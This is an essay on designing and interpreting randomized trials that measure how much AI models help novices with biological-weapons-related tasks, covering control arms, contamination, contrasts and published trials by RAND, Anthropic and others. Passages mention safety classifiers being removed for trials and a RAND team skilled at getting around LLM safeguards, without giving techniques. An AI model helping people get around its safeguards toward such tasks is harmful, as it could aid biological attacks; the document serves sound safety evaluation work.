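Safeguards also affect which actor the arm resembles. Participants who use models with the usual safeguards resemble ordinary customers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so participants in the LLM arm were closer to actors who had found a way around those filters.

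Logs of prompts and answers show who used the AI system and how much. McCaslin and colleagues report that participants often use it less than researchers expect, and that some rely on it so heavily that they neglect the web. Researchers should remind participants in the AI-assisted arm that they can still use the control arm's resources, but shouldn't force them to use either those resources or the AI system, because a real threat actor would choose which to use.

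### What the arms must share

A trial can follow the one-resource rule for information and still break it elsewhere.

| Held equal | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|
| Time | The arm with longer sessions also gets more practice. |
| Pay | The arm with higher pay or a larger bonus may try harder. |
| Devices | An arm with better phones or laptops can do things the other can't, such as photographing its equipment clearly. |
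| Instructions | The arm with the fuller task description has more information. |
| Training | The arm that takes a course may learn about the subject as well as the AI system. |

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a course given only to the AI-assisted arm may also teach some of the subject, which would inflate the difference between the arms. This is an easy mistake to make, because it seems pointless to teach people to use a tool they won't have. Suppose access to an AI system raises scores by 12 points, and the examples in the course would raise them by another 8 even without the AI. The measured gain is 20 points, and crediting the AI with all of it overstates its effect by two thirds.

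Without a training course, people who don't know how to use an AI system may get little from it. The usual remedy is to train everyone, as Hong and colleagues did with their four-hour course. Both arms took the course, although one line in the paper lists LLM training as part of the LLM arm's treatment. It used generic examples and avoided the study's tasks. The 76 people who ended up in the internet arm spent about 300 hours in total learning to use tools that they then could not use in the trial. Four hours each is little in a trial with 156 hours of sessions per person, but it would matter more in a trial that lasts an afternoon.

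Even this course may have been too general, because 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether a cell culture looks healthy. A more specific course might have helped, as long as both arms took it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants by the hour, with bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated. They also warn that bonuses give people a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the participants on their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for high scores. They argue that these participants had little to gain from breaking the rules, but the same pay scheme also gave them little to gain from doing well. Bonuses seem safer in a supervised laboratory than in a study where people work at home.

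Researchers can't equalise expectations, because participants know whether they have an AI system and no convincing placebo exists. People without one may give up sooner. Hong and colleagues checked for this with a workload questionnaire, and the two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. But over the eight weeks, participants in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those in the LLM arm became less impressed with the help they were getting.

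### How breaches distort the result

Contamination occurs when control participants get help from the AI system that the trial is supposed to withhold. If the AI is useful, contamination makes uplift look smaller. Suppose using the AI raises every participant's score by 20 points, but 10% of the control arm secretly uses it and 10% of the AI-assisted arm never does. The difference between the arms is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 20, or 16 points. In a misuse trial, this error is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

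Participants in a control arm can use a chatbot at home, so Hong and colleagues banned AI use and all private study of the tasks outside sessions. During sessions, participants used Chromebooks and smartphones that the team had issued, and software recorded which programs and websites they used. The two arms worked in separate spaces, which made it harder to share answers. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of an LLM on their own platform but acknowledge that they could not rule out use elsewhere.

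Software can't record everything participants do, particularly in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that staff need to observe participants directly, for safety as well as for data. Staff who enforce the rules on AI use have to know who is allowed to use it, so they shouldn't also score the work. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators who knew the assignments and collected the samples, while other staff did the scoring.

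At the end of the study, the team asked participants in the internet arm whether they had used AI during it. Of the 76 participants, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Removing the four who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions. People who broke the rules have a reason to lie about it, so four is best treated as a minimum. If all seven who didn't answer had also used AI, the total would be 11, or about 14% of the arm. Frequent use would matter more, but none of the four reported using AI in more than a quarter of sessions.

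Dropping rule-breakers from the main analysis can bias the result. People who cheat may be those who are struggling or the most ambitious, so if they are removed from one arm, the arms are no longer alike. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned and report a second analysis of those who followed the rules. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their main analysis, including 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. On the cell culture task, the LLM arm's advantage was 13.6 percentage points among everyone (P = 0.059) and 17.2 points among the 128 who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The larger figure is closer to the effect on someone who persists, but random assignment no longer fully protects it from bias.

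When participants are assigned individually, friends or colleagues can end up in different arms, and one can tell the other what the AI said. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the way people influence each other, so a trial in a university might assign whole classes. However, members of a class tend to resemble one another, so 100 students in four classes provide much less information than 100 unconnected people.

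### What the Active Site trial found under these rules

The trial by Hong and colleagues followed the one-resource rule closely. Apart from the AI, both arms had the same resources, including a fully equipped laboratory, and neither had written protocols or a person to consult. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

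The LLM arm completed the three core tasks slightly less often than the comparison arm, 5.2% against 6.6%. A one-sided test of whether the LLM arm did better gave a P value of 0.759. If AI access made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the LLM arm about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI raised completion of the whole sequence.

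After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model estimates that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the model and the data. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The LLM arm also made more partial progress, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

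The two results are compatible. The main outcome counts only people who pass all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants can reverse the comparison, while the combined analysis uses many more successes and failures. But the team chose the combined analysis after the main one was uninformative, and its interval still includes the possibility that the models made participants do worse. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage over the open web, and that a very large one is unlikely.

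These figures depend on the access rules. They come from people who had free literature, no AI in their search results and nobody to ask. A control arm that could phone a helpful biologist might have completed more tasks, and nobody knows whether the benefit of AI would then have been larger or smaller.

### Should the control arm be able to ask for help?

Critics can fairly object that no real attacker has to follow these rules. An attacker who got stuck could post a question on a forum, write to a researcher or ring a friend who studied biology. Participants in the internet arm could do none of this, so they may have had fewer resources than any actor the trial was meant to represent. Critics would instead give both arms every tool a real person would have and withhold only the AI from the control, so that the arms would still differ in just one resource.

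But the researchers would no longer control that resource. A stranger on a forum may paste the question into a chatbot and post the reply, giving the control participant AI help after a short delay. A firewall on the participant's laptop can't prevent this, and the participant may not know it has happened. Open communication also makes expert help very uneven, since one participant might find a patient specialist while another gets no answer. Random assignment balances these differences across the arms on average, but the extra variation makes any effect of AI harder to detect.

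The ban on communication applied to both arms, so it didn't favour either, but it means the result describes novices working alone. For them, a chatbot may be the only thing available that answers questions, whereas somebody with a knowledgeable friend already has part of that benefit. The ban therefore probably made AI look more useful than it would be to a well-connected actor. It could also have made AI look less useful, if a friend would have caught the AI's mistakes. This might matter in molecular cloning, because the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents.

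The control arm had little human contact, but it did have a stocked professional laboratory, which few solitary novices have. Calling it poorer than any real actor is therefore also an exaggeration. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a facility, and acknowledge that this limits what we can conclude from the trial about the real world.

A team that needs human help in its control arm could supply the help itself. Participants in both arms could send a limited number of written questions each week to the same small panel of biologists. The panel would agree not to use AI and would not know which arm a question came from, and staff would keep a record of every exchange. This would cost more than a ban and would still be more orderly than getting help in real life, but it would keep AI out of the control arm much better than open email would.

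The panel is unnecessary if the profile describes a loner who avoids contact for fear of discovery, but hard to leave out if it describes an organised group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such groups turn information into practical capability by pooling their skills and infrastructure, so a control whose members can't speak to one another would remove a group's main advantage.

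## Separating the effect of information from the effect of AI help

Once a team has settled its access rules, it has to choose its contrasts, which are planned comparisons between arms that each answer one question. Six arms make 15 possible pairs, many of which differ in two or more resources, so the team should choose its contrasts before it sees any scores.

In a hypothetical trial, six groups of equally skilled people attempt the same written task, which graders mark out of 100. The average scores below are invented.

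| Arm | Symbol | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | C | 20 |
| Internet-only | I | 45 |
| AI without internet | A | 55 |
| Internet plus AI | IA | 60 |
| Internet plus literature | L | 50 |
| Internet, literature and AI | LA | 61 |

Four contrasts do most of the work:

| Contrast | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | I − C | 45 − 20 = 25 | How much does the open web help someone who would otherwise work from memory? |
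| Better information | L − I | 50 − 45 = 5 | How much do specialist sources add for someone who can already search? |
| AI help for someone who can search | IA − I | 60 − 45 = 15 | How much does the AI system add to the open web? |
| AI as the only source | A − C | 55 − 20 = 35 | How much does the AI system help someone who has nothing else? |

Most misuse trials report only IA − I. The information contrast depends on the task and on how well participants search, and doesn't involve AI. Few real actors have AI as their only source, although someone who runs a downloaded model on an offline laptop to avoid leaving a search history might come close.

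In the "AI without internet" condition, a person still uses the AI system. Zhang and colleagues also tested models alone, and on a molecular biology test the best model scored 0.492, while novices using LLMs scored 0.253. A model's own score measures what it can do when researchers question it directly, while A − C measures how much of that ability people manage to use.

Ratios make the choice of control look even more important. The internet-plus-AI arm scored 1.33 times as much as the internet arm (60 ÷ 45) and 3.0 times as much as the closed-book arm (60 ÷ 20). The larger ratio also includes the 25 points that people could have gained from a search engine without the AI.

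The internet arm appears in three of the four contrasts, so a problem in that arm affects all three. If some of its participants secretly use a chatbot and raise the arm's average from 45 to 48, information appears to add 28 instead of 25, better information 2 instead of 5, and AI help 12 instead of 15. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug.

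These contrasts separate kinds of access, but they don't fully separate facts from reasoning. The 15-point gain from AI help reflects explanations and corrections that no web page would have offered, but also facts that participants could have found online and didn't. Asking participants what helped them doesn't resolve this. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 35% of those with LLMs rated conceptual explanations as most useful, 25% chose finding information, and 12% chose spotting errors. Yet when the team used a language model to label the written answers, they found that LLM access raised the share with a major error correction by 37 percentage points (confidence interval about 6 to 67) and had no clear effect on independent explanation. The researchers suspect that correcting errors did more for scores than explanation did, but the wide interval makes the labels weak evidence too.

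### When AI and the web replace each other

In the invented example, AI adds 35 points for people without the internet and only 15 for people with it. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(IA − I) − (A − C) = 15 − 35 = −20

The interaction is also −20 points when calculated from the effect of the internet, which adds 25 points for people without AI and 5 for people with it (5 − 25 = −20). A negative interaction means the two resources partly replace each other, presumably because a chatbot can supply many of the facts that people would otherwise look up.

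An interaction of zero would mean that each resource added the same amount whether or not people had the other. In a well-known medical trial, heart-attack patients received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Each drug prevented deaths independently, and the benefits added up. A positive interaction would mean that each resource made the other more useful, for example if people could find technical papers online but needed the AI to understand them.

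Because of the interaction, how much of the 40-point gap between the closed-book arm and the internet-plus-AI arm is due to AI depends on which resource people get first. If they get the internet first, it adds 25 points and AI adds another 15. If they get AI first, it adds 35 points and the internet adds another 5. Reports of factorial trials, in which every combination of the factors is an arm, often give the average effect of each factor. Here the average effect of AI is 25 points, the midpoint of 15 and 35, which is wrong both for people who can search the internet and for people who can't. In misuse questions, the modelled actor usually has the internet already when the new AI system arrives, so the relevant figure is 15 points.

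People seem to use LLMs in place of some web searches. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with LLMs made fewer web searches than those in the internet arm. But the trial can't show whether LLMs also substitute for the web in their effect on results, because no arm had LLMs without web access.

A ceiling on scores could also produce a clearly negative interaction. Suppose that about a third of the marks in the example depended on skills that no novice could learn in the time allowed. Scores could then hardly rise above 65, and people with either resource would have little left to gain from the other, even if the AI and the web helped in entirely different ways.

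The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the scores were instead 10 from memory, 40 with the internet, 20 with AI and 55 with both. AI adds 10 points without the internet and 15 with it, so the two resources reinforce each other when the effect is measured in points. But AI doubles the score without the internet and multiplies it by only about 1.4 with it, so they look like substitutes when the effect is measured as a ratio. Both descriptions are correct, so a team that wants to make a claim about interaction should say beforehand which scale it will use.

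Interactions are also hard to estimate because the calculation combines the random error of four averages instead of two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* singles them out as needing particular attention to power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. A team that only wants to know what AI adds for someone who can search doesn't need the interaction and can divide its participants between the internet arm and the internet-plus-AI arm.

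### Why arms come in matched pairs

For an actor with a university library, the uplift in the example is LA − L, or 61 − 50 = 11 points. Calculating this requires two arms with specialist literature, one with the AI system and one without. The main consequence for design is that a better-resourced control needs an AI-assisted arm with the same resources. The six arms in the example form three matched pairs, with and without AI at each level of access (closed-book, internet and literature).

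It is tempting to save an arm by comparing the internet-plus-AI arm with the literature arm. That gives 60 − 50 = 10 points, which looks reassuringly close to 11, but only by coincidence. The comparison is equivalent to the effect of AI help minus the effect of better information:

IA − L = (IA − I) − (L − I) = 15 − 5 = 10

This formula leaves out the score of people with both literature and AI. The uplift for an actor with a library would have been 25 points if those people had averaged 75 and zero if they had averaged 50, but the unmatched comparison would have given 10 in both cases.

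The 60-against-50 comparison does show whether AI can replace the literature. For people who already have the web and could add either a chatbot or paid journals, the chatbot is better by 10 points. That matters to a librarian with a fixed budget and to a government considering restricting access to sensitive papers, although the government would learn more from LA − IA. In the example, literature adds 5 points for people without AI but only 1 for people with it, so a restriction would do little to hold back someone who had the AI system.

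Meta's planning trial gave extra literature only to the AI-assisted arm, which mixes the effect of the literature with the effect of AI help. In the example, the equivalent comparison is LA − I, or 61 − 45 = 16 points, of which 5 come from the literature and 11 from adding AI to it.

Drug researchers call the medical version of a matched pair an add-on study. All the patients receive the standard treatment, and a random half also receive the new drug. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US drug regulator's edition of an international guideline known as ICH E10, notes that this design is useful only when the standard treatment leaves room for improvement. It is also generally likely to succeed only when the two treatments work in different ways, and it establishes a benefit only for the combination. If an AI system mostly repeats what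 people can find with a search engine, an uplift trial will probably find little benefit from adding it. That result would be correct for an actor who can search, but it wouldn't show that the system is useless to someone without a search engine.

Matched pairs are expensive because each richer control adds two arms. A team that can afford only one of the two literature arms may still want the one without AI to measure the effect of better information, but it shouldn't use that arm to estimate uplift for an actor with library access.

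### Using a closed-book arm to test the task

A closed-book arm can be useful even without a matching closed-book arm that adds AI, because it can help interpret a null result. If a trial finds no difference between the internet arm and the internet-plus-AI arm, the AI may not have helped, or the scores on that task may not have been able to reflect any amount of help.

Drug trials have the same ambiguity. When a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have detected an effective drug. The FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to "distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, even drugs supported by many good trials do not reliably beat a placebo in new ones.

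One remedy is a three-arm trial with a placebo, the new drug and an older drug known to work. If the older drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial probably couldn't detect a benefit, so researchers learn little about the new drug.

In an uplift trial, working from memory serves as the placebo and web search as the older drug. If people average 20 from memory, 45 with web search, and 46 with web search and AI, then information clearly improves scores on the task, and the one-point gain suggests that AI adds little for people who can search. If the average from memory were 44 instead, we could conclude almost nothing about AI, because web search would have barely raised scores either.

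The FDA's advice on side effects is even closer to the misuse case. To show that a drug does not cause some harm, a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. Otherwise, a finding of "no difference" might only mean that the trial could not have detected the harm. Similarly, a company that claims its model gives attackers no meaningful help should be able to show that its trial would have detected meaningful help from some source.

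The check also helps outsiders, who can't easily tell how carefully a company ran its trial. Careless grading, half-hearted participants and leaks between arms all tend to shrink differences. The FDA warns that researchers who hope to find no difference may have much less reason to prevent these problems than researchers who hope to find one. A large published gap between the closed-book and internet arms at least shows that the trial could detect a large difference.

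The analogy is imperfect, because researchers in the three-arm drug trial compare the new drug with the placebo, whereas in an uplift trial they add the AI to the web. A gap between 20 and 45 shows that scores can rise to 45, but not that they can rise further. To test that, a team needs an arm with something better than plain search. In the example, the literature arm's average of 50 shows that there was at least some room above 45. If the literature didn't help either, the team could give a small group a detailed worked guide or an hour with a specialist.

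A task can also measure the benefit of information without measuring the benefit of other kinds of help. For example, participants with web access might score much higher on a written test of facts than participants working from memory, but the test might not include diagnosing a failed experiment, which may be where an AI system is most useful.

The closed-book arm helps show whether the trial could detect a difference between groups, but the team must decide whether to include it before seeing the main result. The arm is useful if that result is null. If people with the web and AI clearly beat people with the web alone, the trial has already shown that it could detect a difference, and the arm wasn't needed for this purpose. A small pilot with a closed-book group is a less expensive way to catch a bad task, but pilots can mislead. Hong and colleagues piloted their laboratory tasks and consulted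 experts, and novices still found the tasks considerably harder than expected.

### Reading flat results

When the closed-book and internet arms get the same score, the level of that score and the result of the AI-assisted arm both matter.

| Closed-book | Internet | Internet plus AI | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 82 | Participants already knew enough, or the instructions gave the answers away. The trial is poor evidence about the AI. |
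| 10 | 11 | 12 | Nothing helped. The task may be too hard, too short or dependent on a skill that people can't get from a screen. |
| 20 | 21 | 50 | The web was no use to these participants, but the AI was. The task can detect help, and nearly all the help came from the AI. |

In the third pattern, the answers may not be online, or they may be online but too hard for novices to find or follow. A literature arm, in which participants also have paid journals and textbooks, helps to tell these apart. If that arm does much better than the web-only arm, the open web was missing something. If both arms score about 21, more sources were not enough, and the AI was probably finding, explaining or applying material that participants couldn't use unaided.

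All of these interpretations are valid only if the true scores are close. In a trial with ten people in each arm, averages of 20 and 21 might be compatible with a true difference of 15 points in either direction. The team should publish the confidence interval for the information contrast, and call the arms equal only if the interval excludes differences large enough to matter.

Near-zero scores in every arm are a common problem in laboratory work. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% for the internet arm and 27.0% for the LLM arm. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

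A closed-book arm wouldn't have fixed the problem with that outcome. The internet arm's completion rate was 6.6%, so people working from memory could have trailed it by at most 6.6 percentage points. It is better to score smaller steps, as the team did. Partial credit can distinguish people who nearly finished from people who never started, and it leaves more room for scores to differ between any two arms.

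At the other end of the scale, if people average 96 from memory, 97 with the web and 98 with the web and AI, there is little room to improve. The obvious solution is to ask harder questions. Completion times may also reveal a difference that final scores hide. In the laboratory trial, the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, although its higher completion rate fell just short of statistical significance. A deadline can hide or exaggerate such an advantage, depending on when it falls. A team that cares about speed should therefore record both whether and when people finish.

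### Ladders in other fields

Researchers outside biosecurity have run experiments with no tools, search and AI as separate arms. The best known is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 54 people from five universities in the Boston area, 18 to each arm, to write essays with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a search engine or with no tools. The GPT-4o group could use nothing else. The search group could visit any website but no chatbots, and their searches included a command that removes AI-written answers. Participants wrote three essays over four months, each time wearing a headset that recorded electrical activity in their brains.

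The researchers found that connectivity between brain regions was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the GPT-4o group. The GPT-4o group also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after writing them. From these results, the researchers argued that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

The design compares a search group and a GPT-4o group with a group that had no tools. No group had both search and GPT-4o, so the design can't show what GPT-4o adds for someone who can already search, or measure an interaction between the two. Comparing the GPT-4o group with the search group shows only the effect of replacing one tool with the other.

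The search arm was still useful. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the GPT-4o group was worse at quoting their essays than both other groups, while the search group and the unaided group did not differ significantly. Without the search arm, the experiment couldn't have shown whether any outside source makes people remember their essays less well. The search arm suggests that the problem lies with the chatbot or the way people used it. Stanković and colleagues also treat the result as showing that search had no effect, but groups of 18 are too small to support that conclusion. Still, the result fits badly with the claim that the mental drawbacks increase steadily with the amount of outside help.

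Stanković and colleagues also make other serious criticisms. They estimate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual 80% chance would require roughly 100, but the study had only 54. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for multiple testing. Their report also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in a fourth session, when 18 participants switched between GPT-4o and no tools. In that session people returned to topics they had already written about, and no group kept its original tool, so practice could account for some of the changes. Stanković and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that using an LLM harms performance itself. The experiment is still useful as a model for access rules, but its results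 don't give a reliable estimate of the size of any effect.

Design research has used a similar set of conditions. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which novice designers worked with the AI image generator Midjourney, with an ordinary image search or with no aid. Those with Midjourney produced less varied designs than either of the other groups, and often copied elements from the AI's pictures. The search condition helps to separate the effect of looking at pictures from the effect of having an AI make them.

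Two studies of university students tested Google alone, GPT alone and both together, but not unaided work. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students doing academic tasks such as coding and summarising averaged 78% with Google, 83% with GPT and 90% with both. In *Search in Transition* (2026), which used English-language test problems, the figures were 80%, 88% and 90%.

At face value, adding an LLM to search raised scores by 12 points in *Rethinking Search* and 10 in *Search in Transition*, while adding search to an LLM raised them by 7 and 2. The interaction can't be calculated without the missing closed-book score, C, but the other three scores narrow it down. For *Rethinking Search*, it is 90 − 78 − 83 + C, or C − 71, so the tools partly substituted for each other if unaided students would have averaged less than 71%. For *Search in Transition*, the threshold is 78%. Substitution therefore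 seems likely in both, although scores of 90% also leave little room for a second tool to help.

Neither study is strong evidence that using both tools caused students to do better. *Rethinking Search* grouped students by their strategy for using the tools. If they chose the strategy themselves, those who combined both may have been more careful students. In *Search in Transition*, students who used both tools took 35 minutes on average, compared with 31 for search alone and 24 for an LLM alone, so some of their advantage may have come from working longer.

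Other researchers deliberately limit participants to one tool at a time. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), 40 pairs of students each completed four tasks, one with Google and one with each of three AI agents. They had up to 20 minutes per task, and in the agent conditions they weren't allowed to switch to another search tool. This design suits a company choosing which product to build, but for a misuse question it has the same drawback as the student trials that made people give up search to use a chatbot.

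### What misuse trials have and haven't measured

No published misuse trial appears to have included a closed-book arm, or a literature arm alongside a plain internet arm. Companies may have run such trials privately.

The closest example of a literature condition is a virology task in which Zhang and colleagues gave the key paper to both arms, and the advantage of having LLMs disappeared. In the notation above, that result estimates LA − L, the effect of AI for someone who already has the right source. It doesn't show how much the paper changed that effect, because nobody attempted the same task without it. Comparing the result with the team's other seven sets of tasks doesn't help much, because they differed in subject, format and difficulty as well as in whether participants received a paper. Two more arms on the virology task, both without the paper, would have allowed a direct test.

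Existing trials allow some inferences about the missing closed-book arms. On the virology troubleshooting test, the internet arm in the trial by Zhang and colleagues averaged 0.051. Since nobody can score below zero, the web can't have added more than 0.051 to what participants would have scored from memory. Adding LLMs raised the average by 0.226, more than four times that limit. On a test about human pathogens, the internet arm averaged 0.104 and the LLM arm 0.413, so AI help raised the average by at least 2.9 times as much as open information did. A closed-book arm would have added very little for these novices and these questions.

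The same reasoning doesn't help with the cell culture task in the laboratory trial, where 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded. The web might account for nearly all of that success or almost none of it. A closed-book comparison would be most informative here, but also least practical because the task took weeks. A team could instead ask a small separate group to attempt, from memory, whichever early steps fit into one supervised session, and compare their work with the internet arm's work in its first session.

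## Deciding how many AI conditions to include

Published misuse trials with more than two arms have mostly added AI conditions rather than controls. This is understandable, since a company that has just trained two models wants results for both. A second AI arm can be worthwhile, but it only compares one form of AI access with another and gives no new information about what the modelled actor could do without AI.

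In the hypothetical trial from the previous section, people with the web averaged 45 points and people with the web and an AI system averaged 60. Suppose the second group used a new model in an ordinary chat window. The team could add any of the conditions below, whose scores are also invented. An agent is an AI system that carries out multiple steps by itself, such as searching, running code and checking the result, instead of answering one message at a time.

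| Added condition | Average score | Compare with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web plus an older model in a chat window | 54 | Web plus the new model in a chat window (60) | The new model adds 6 points for someone who would otherwise use the older one. |
| Web plus the new model as an agent | 68 | Web plus the new model in a chat window (60) | The agent's extra abilities add 8 points. |
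| The new model as an agent, working alone | 66 | A person with the web and the same agent (68) | The person adds 2 points. |

An arm with an older model is a suitable control for the many actors who already have one. The 15-point gap between 45 and 60 applies only to someone who has never used a chatbot. Both models need the same safeguards. If the older model refuses dangerous questions and the team has removed the new model's safeguards, some of the 6-point gap between them comes from the older model's refusals rather than a difference in ability.

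A team interested in several models can instead give one arm a choice of all of them, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. This needs fewer participants, but the team can't tell which model helped. The choice may also matter less than expected, since only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4 after Zhang and colleagues added it to the options halfway through data collection.

Comparing chat and agent conditions matters most when a company could release the two versions separately, or when the modelled actor would struggle with steps that an agent can do unprompted.

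A model working alone has no participants, so it isn't strictly an arm and its score isn't uplift. The score is still relevant to an actor who would hand the task to the model. It should be compared with the score of people who have the same agent. Comparing the lone agent's 66 points with the 60 points of people using chat would combine the effects of two changes, removing the person and adding the agent's tools.

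One AI arm is enough when the decision concerns one model and the threat actor would use it in one way. A company that plans to release a chatbot with agent features could give participants the full product and compare them with a suitable control group. If a reasonably precise trial finds little uplift from the full product, a weaker version is unlikely to provide much more. A second AI arm makes sense if its result could change the decision. For example, the company might release the chat version but hold back the agent features.

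### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early study with two AI conditions, run by the US research organisation RAND. Teams of three played non-state attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. They used LLMs from summer 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The main comparison involved 12 "red" cells. The suggested make-up of each cell was one strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with LLM experience. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three cells. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labelled LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. The cells could use English-language websites but not the dark web or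 printed sources. Every cell, including those without an LLM, received a two-page introduction to AI assistants that covered ways around their safeguards.

Four biologists scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security specialists scored their operational feasibility, from 1 for an unworkable plan to 9 for a flawless one. RAND combined the two scores using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven plans. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 overall, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 5.

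| Scenario | Internet only | Internet plus LLM A | Internet plus LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only cells (P = 0.64). LLM A cells averaged 0.12 points above the internet-only cells (P = 0.87), and LLM B cells averaged 0.56 points below them (P = 0.25). None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only four cells in each condition, the study could have missed a substantial effect.

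One unusual team could also change the average considerably. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and it had the lowest score of the four internet-only cells. Without scenario 4, the LLM cells' deficit would grow from 0.22 to 0.56 points, though that isn't a reason to discard the scenario.

The second AI condition was most useful for interpreting the null result. Chat logs and interviews suggest that the two models failed to help for different reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and some users spent a lot of time checking it. If RAND had tested only LLM A, readers might have concluded that refusals were the main obstacle. The experience with LLM B suggests that fewer refusals weren't enough, although this evidence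 comes from logs and users' accounts rather than from the scores.

RAND also ran three cells with other backgrounds, all on scenario 3. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. One used LLM A and scored 2.12, and the other used LLM B and scored 1.25. After the red cells had trouble getting useful answers, RAND added a "black" cell skilled at getting around LLM safeguards but with no biological or operational experience. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells.

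The black cell's lead is uncertain because only four specialists scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.5 from its score would give 4.74, below the best red cell's 5.11.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that a team's make-up probably mattered more than access to an LLM. The wide spread of scores supports this. But every crimson and black cell had an LLM, so the study can't show how much either kind of team gained from using it.

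### Anthropic's trials from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has reported its uplift trials in system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. The trial designs have changed considerably from one card to the next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the results of the two-day planning trial, which had groups of 8 to 10 people recruited by Anthropic through two outside firms. The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

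In this trial, the second AI arm informed Anthropic's decision about which models needed its stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need them, but couldn't rule out that Opus 4 did. Two details weaken the comparison between the models. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. The trial's description also doesn't define its ± figures. The 21-point gap between the models is unlikely to be chance if these are standard deviations, but easily could be if they are standard errors.

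In the next trial, people with doctorates wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that participants using that model scored 0.668 on average, with an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier testing, the averages were 0.498 and 8.36 failures with Opus 4, and 0.403 and 9.57 failures with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

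The 0.17-point improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 overstates what the newer model added, because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic found that the AI group's average was 1.97 times its control group's for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 times for Opus 4, which implies control averages of about 0.34 and 0.27. Subtracting the controls' improvement of roughly 0.07 leaves about 0.10 points that a better model might explain, though some of this could have come from people with AI making better use of the two extra days.

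In April 2026 Anthropic reported a larger version of the virology trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The 28 participants had doctorates in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence, and each had 16 hours spread over three days.

| Condition | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the card's text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
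| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent without a participant | 5 runs | 4.0 |

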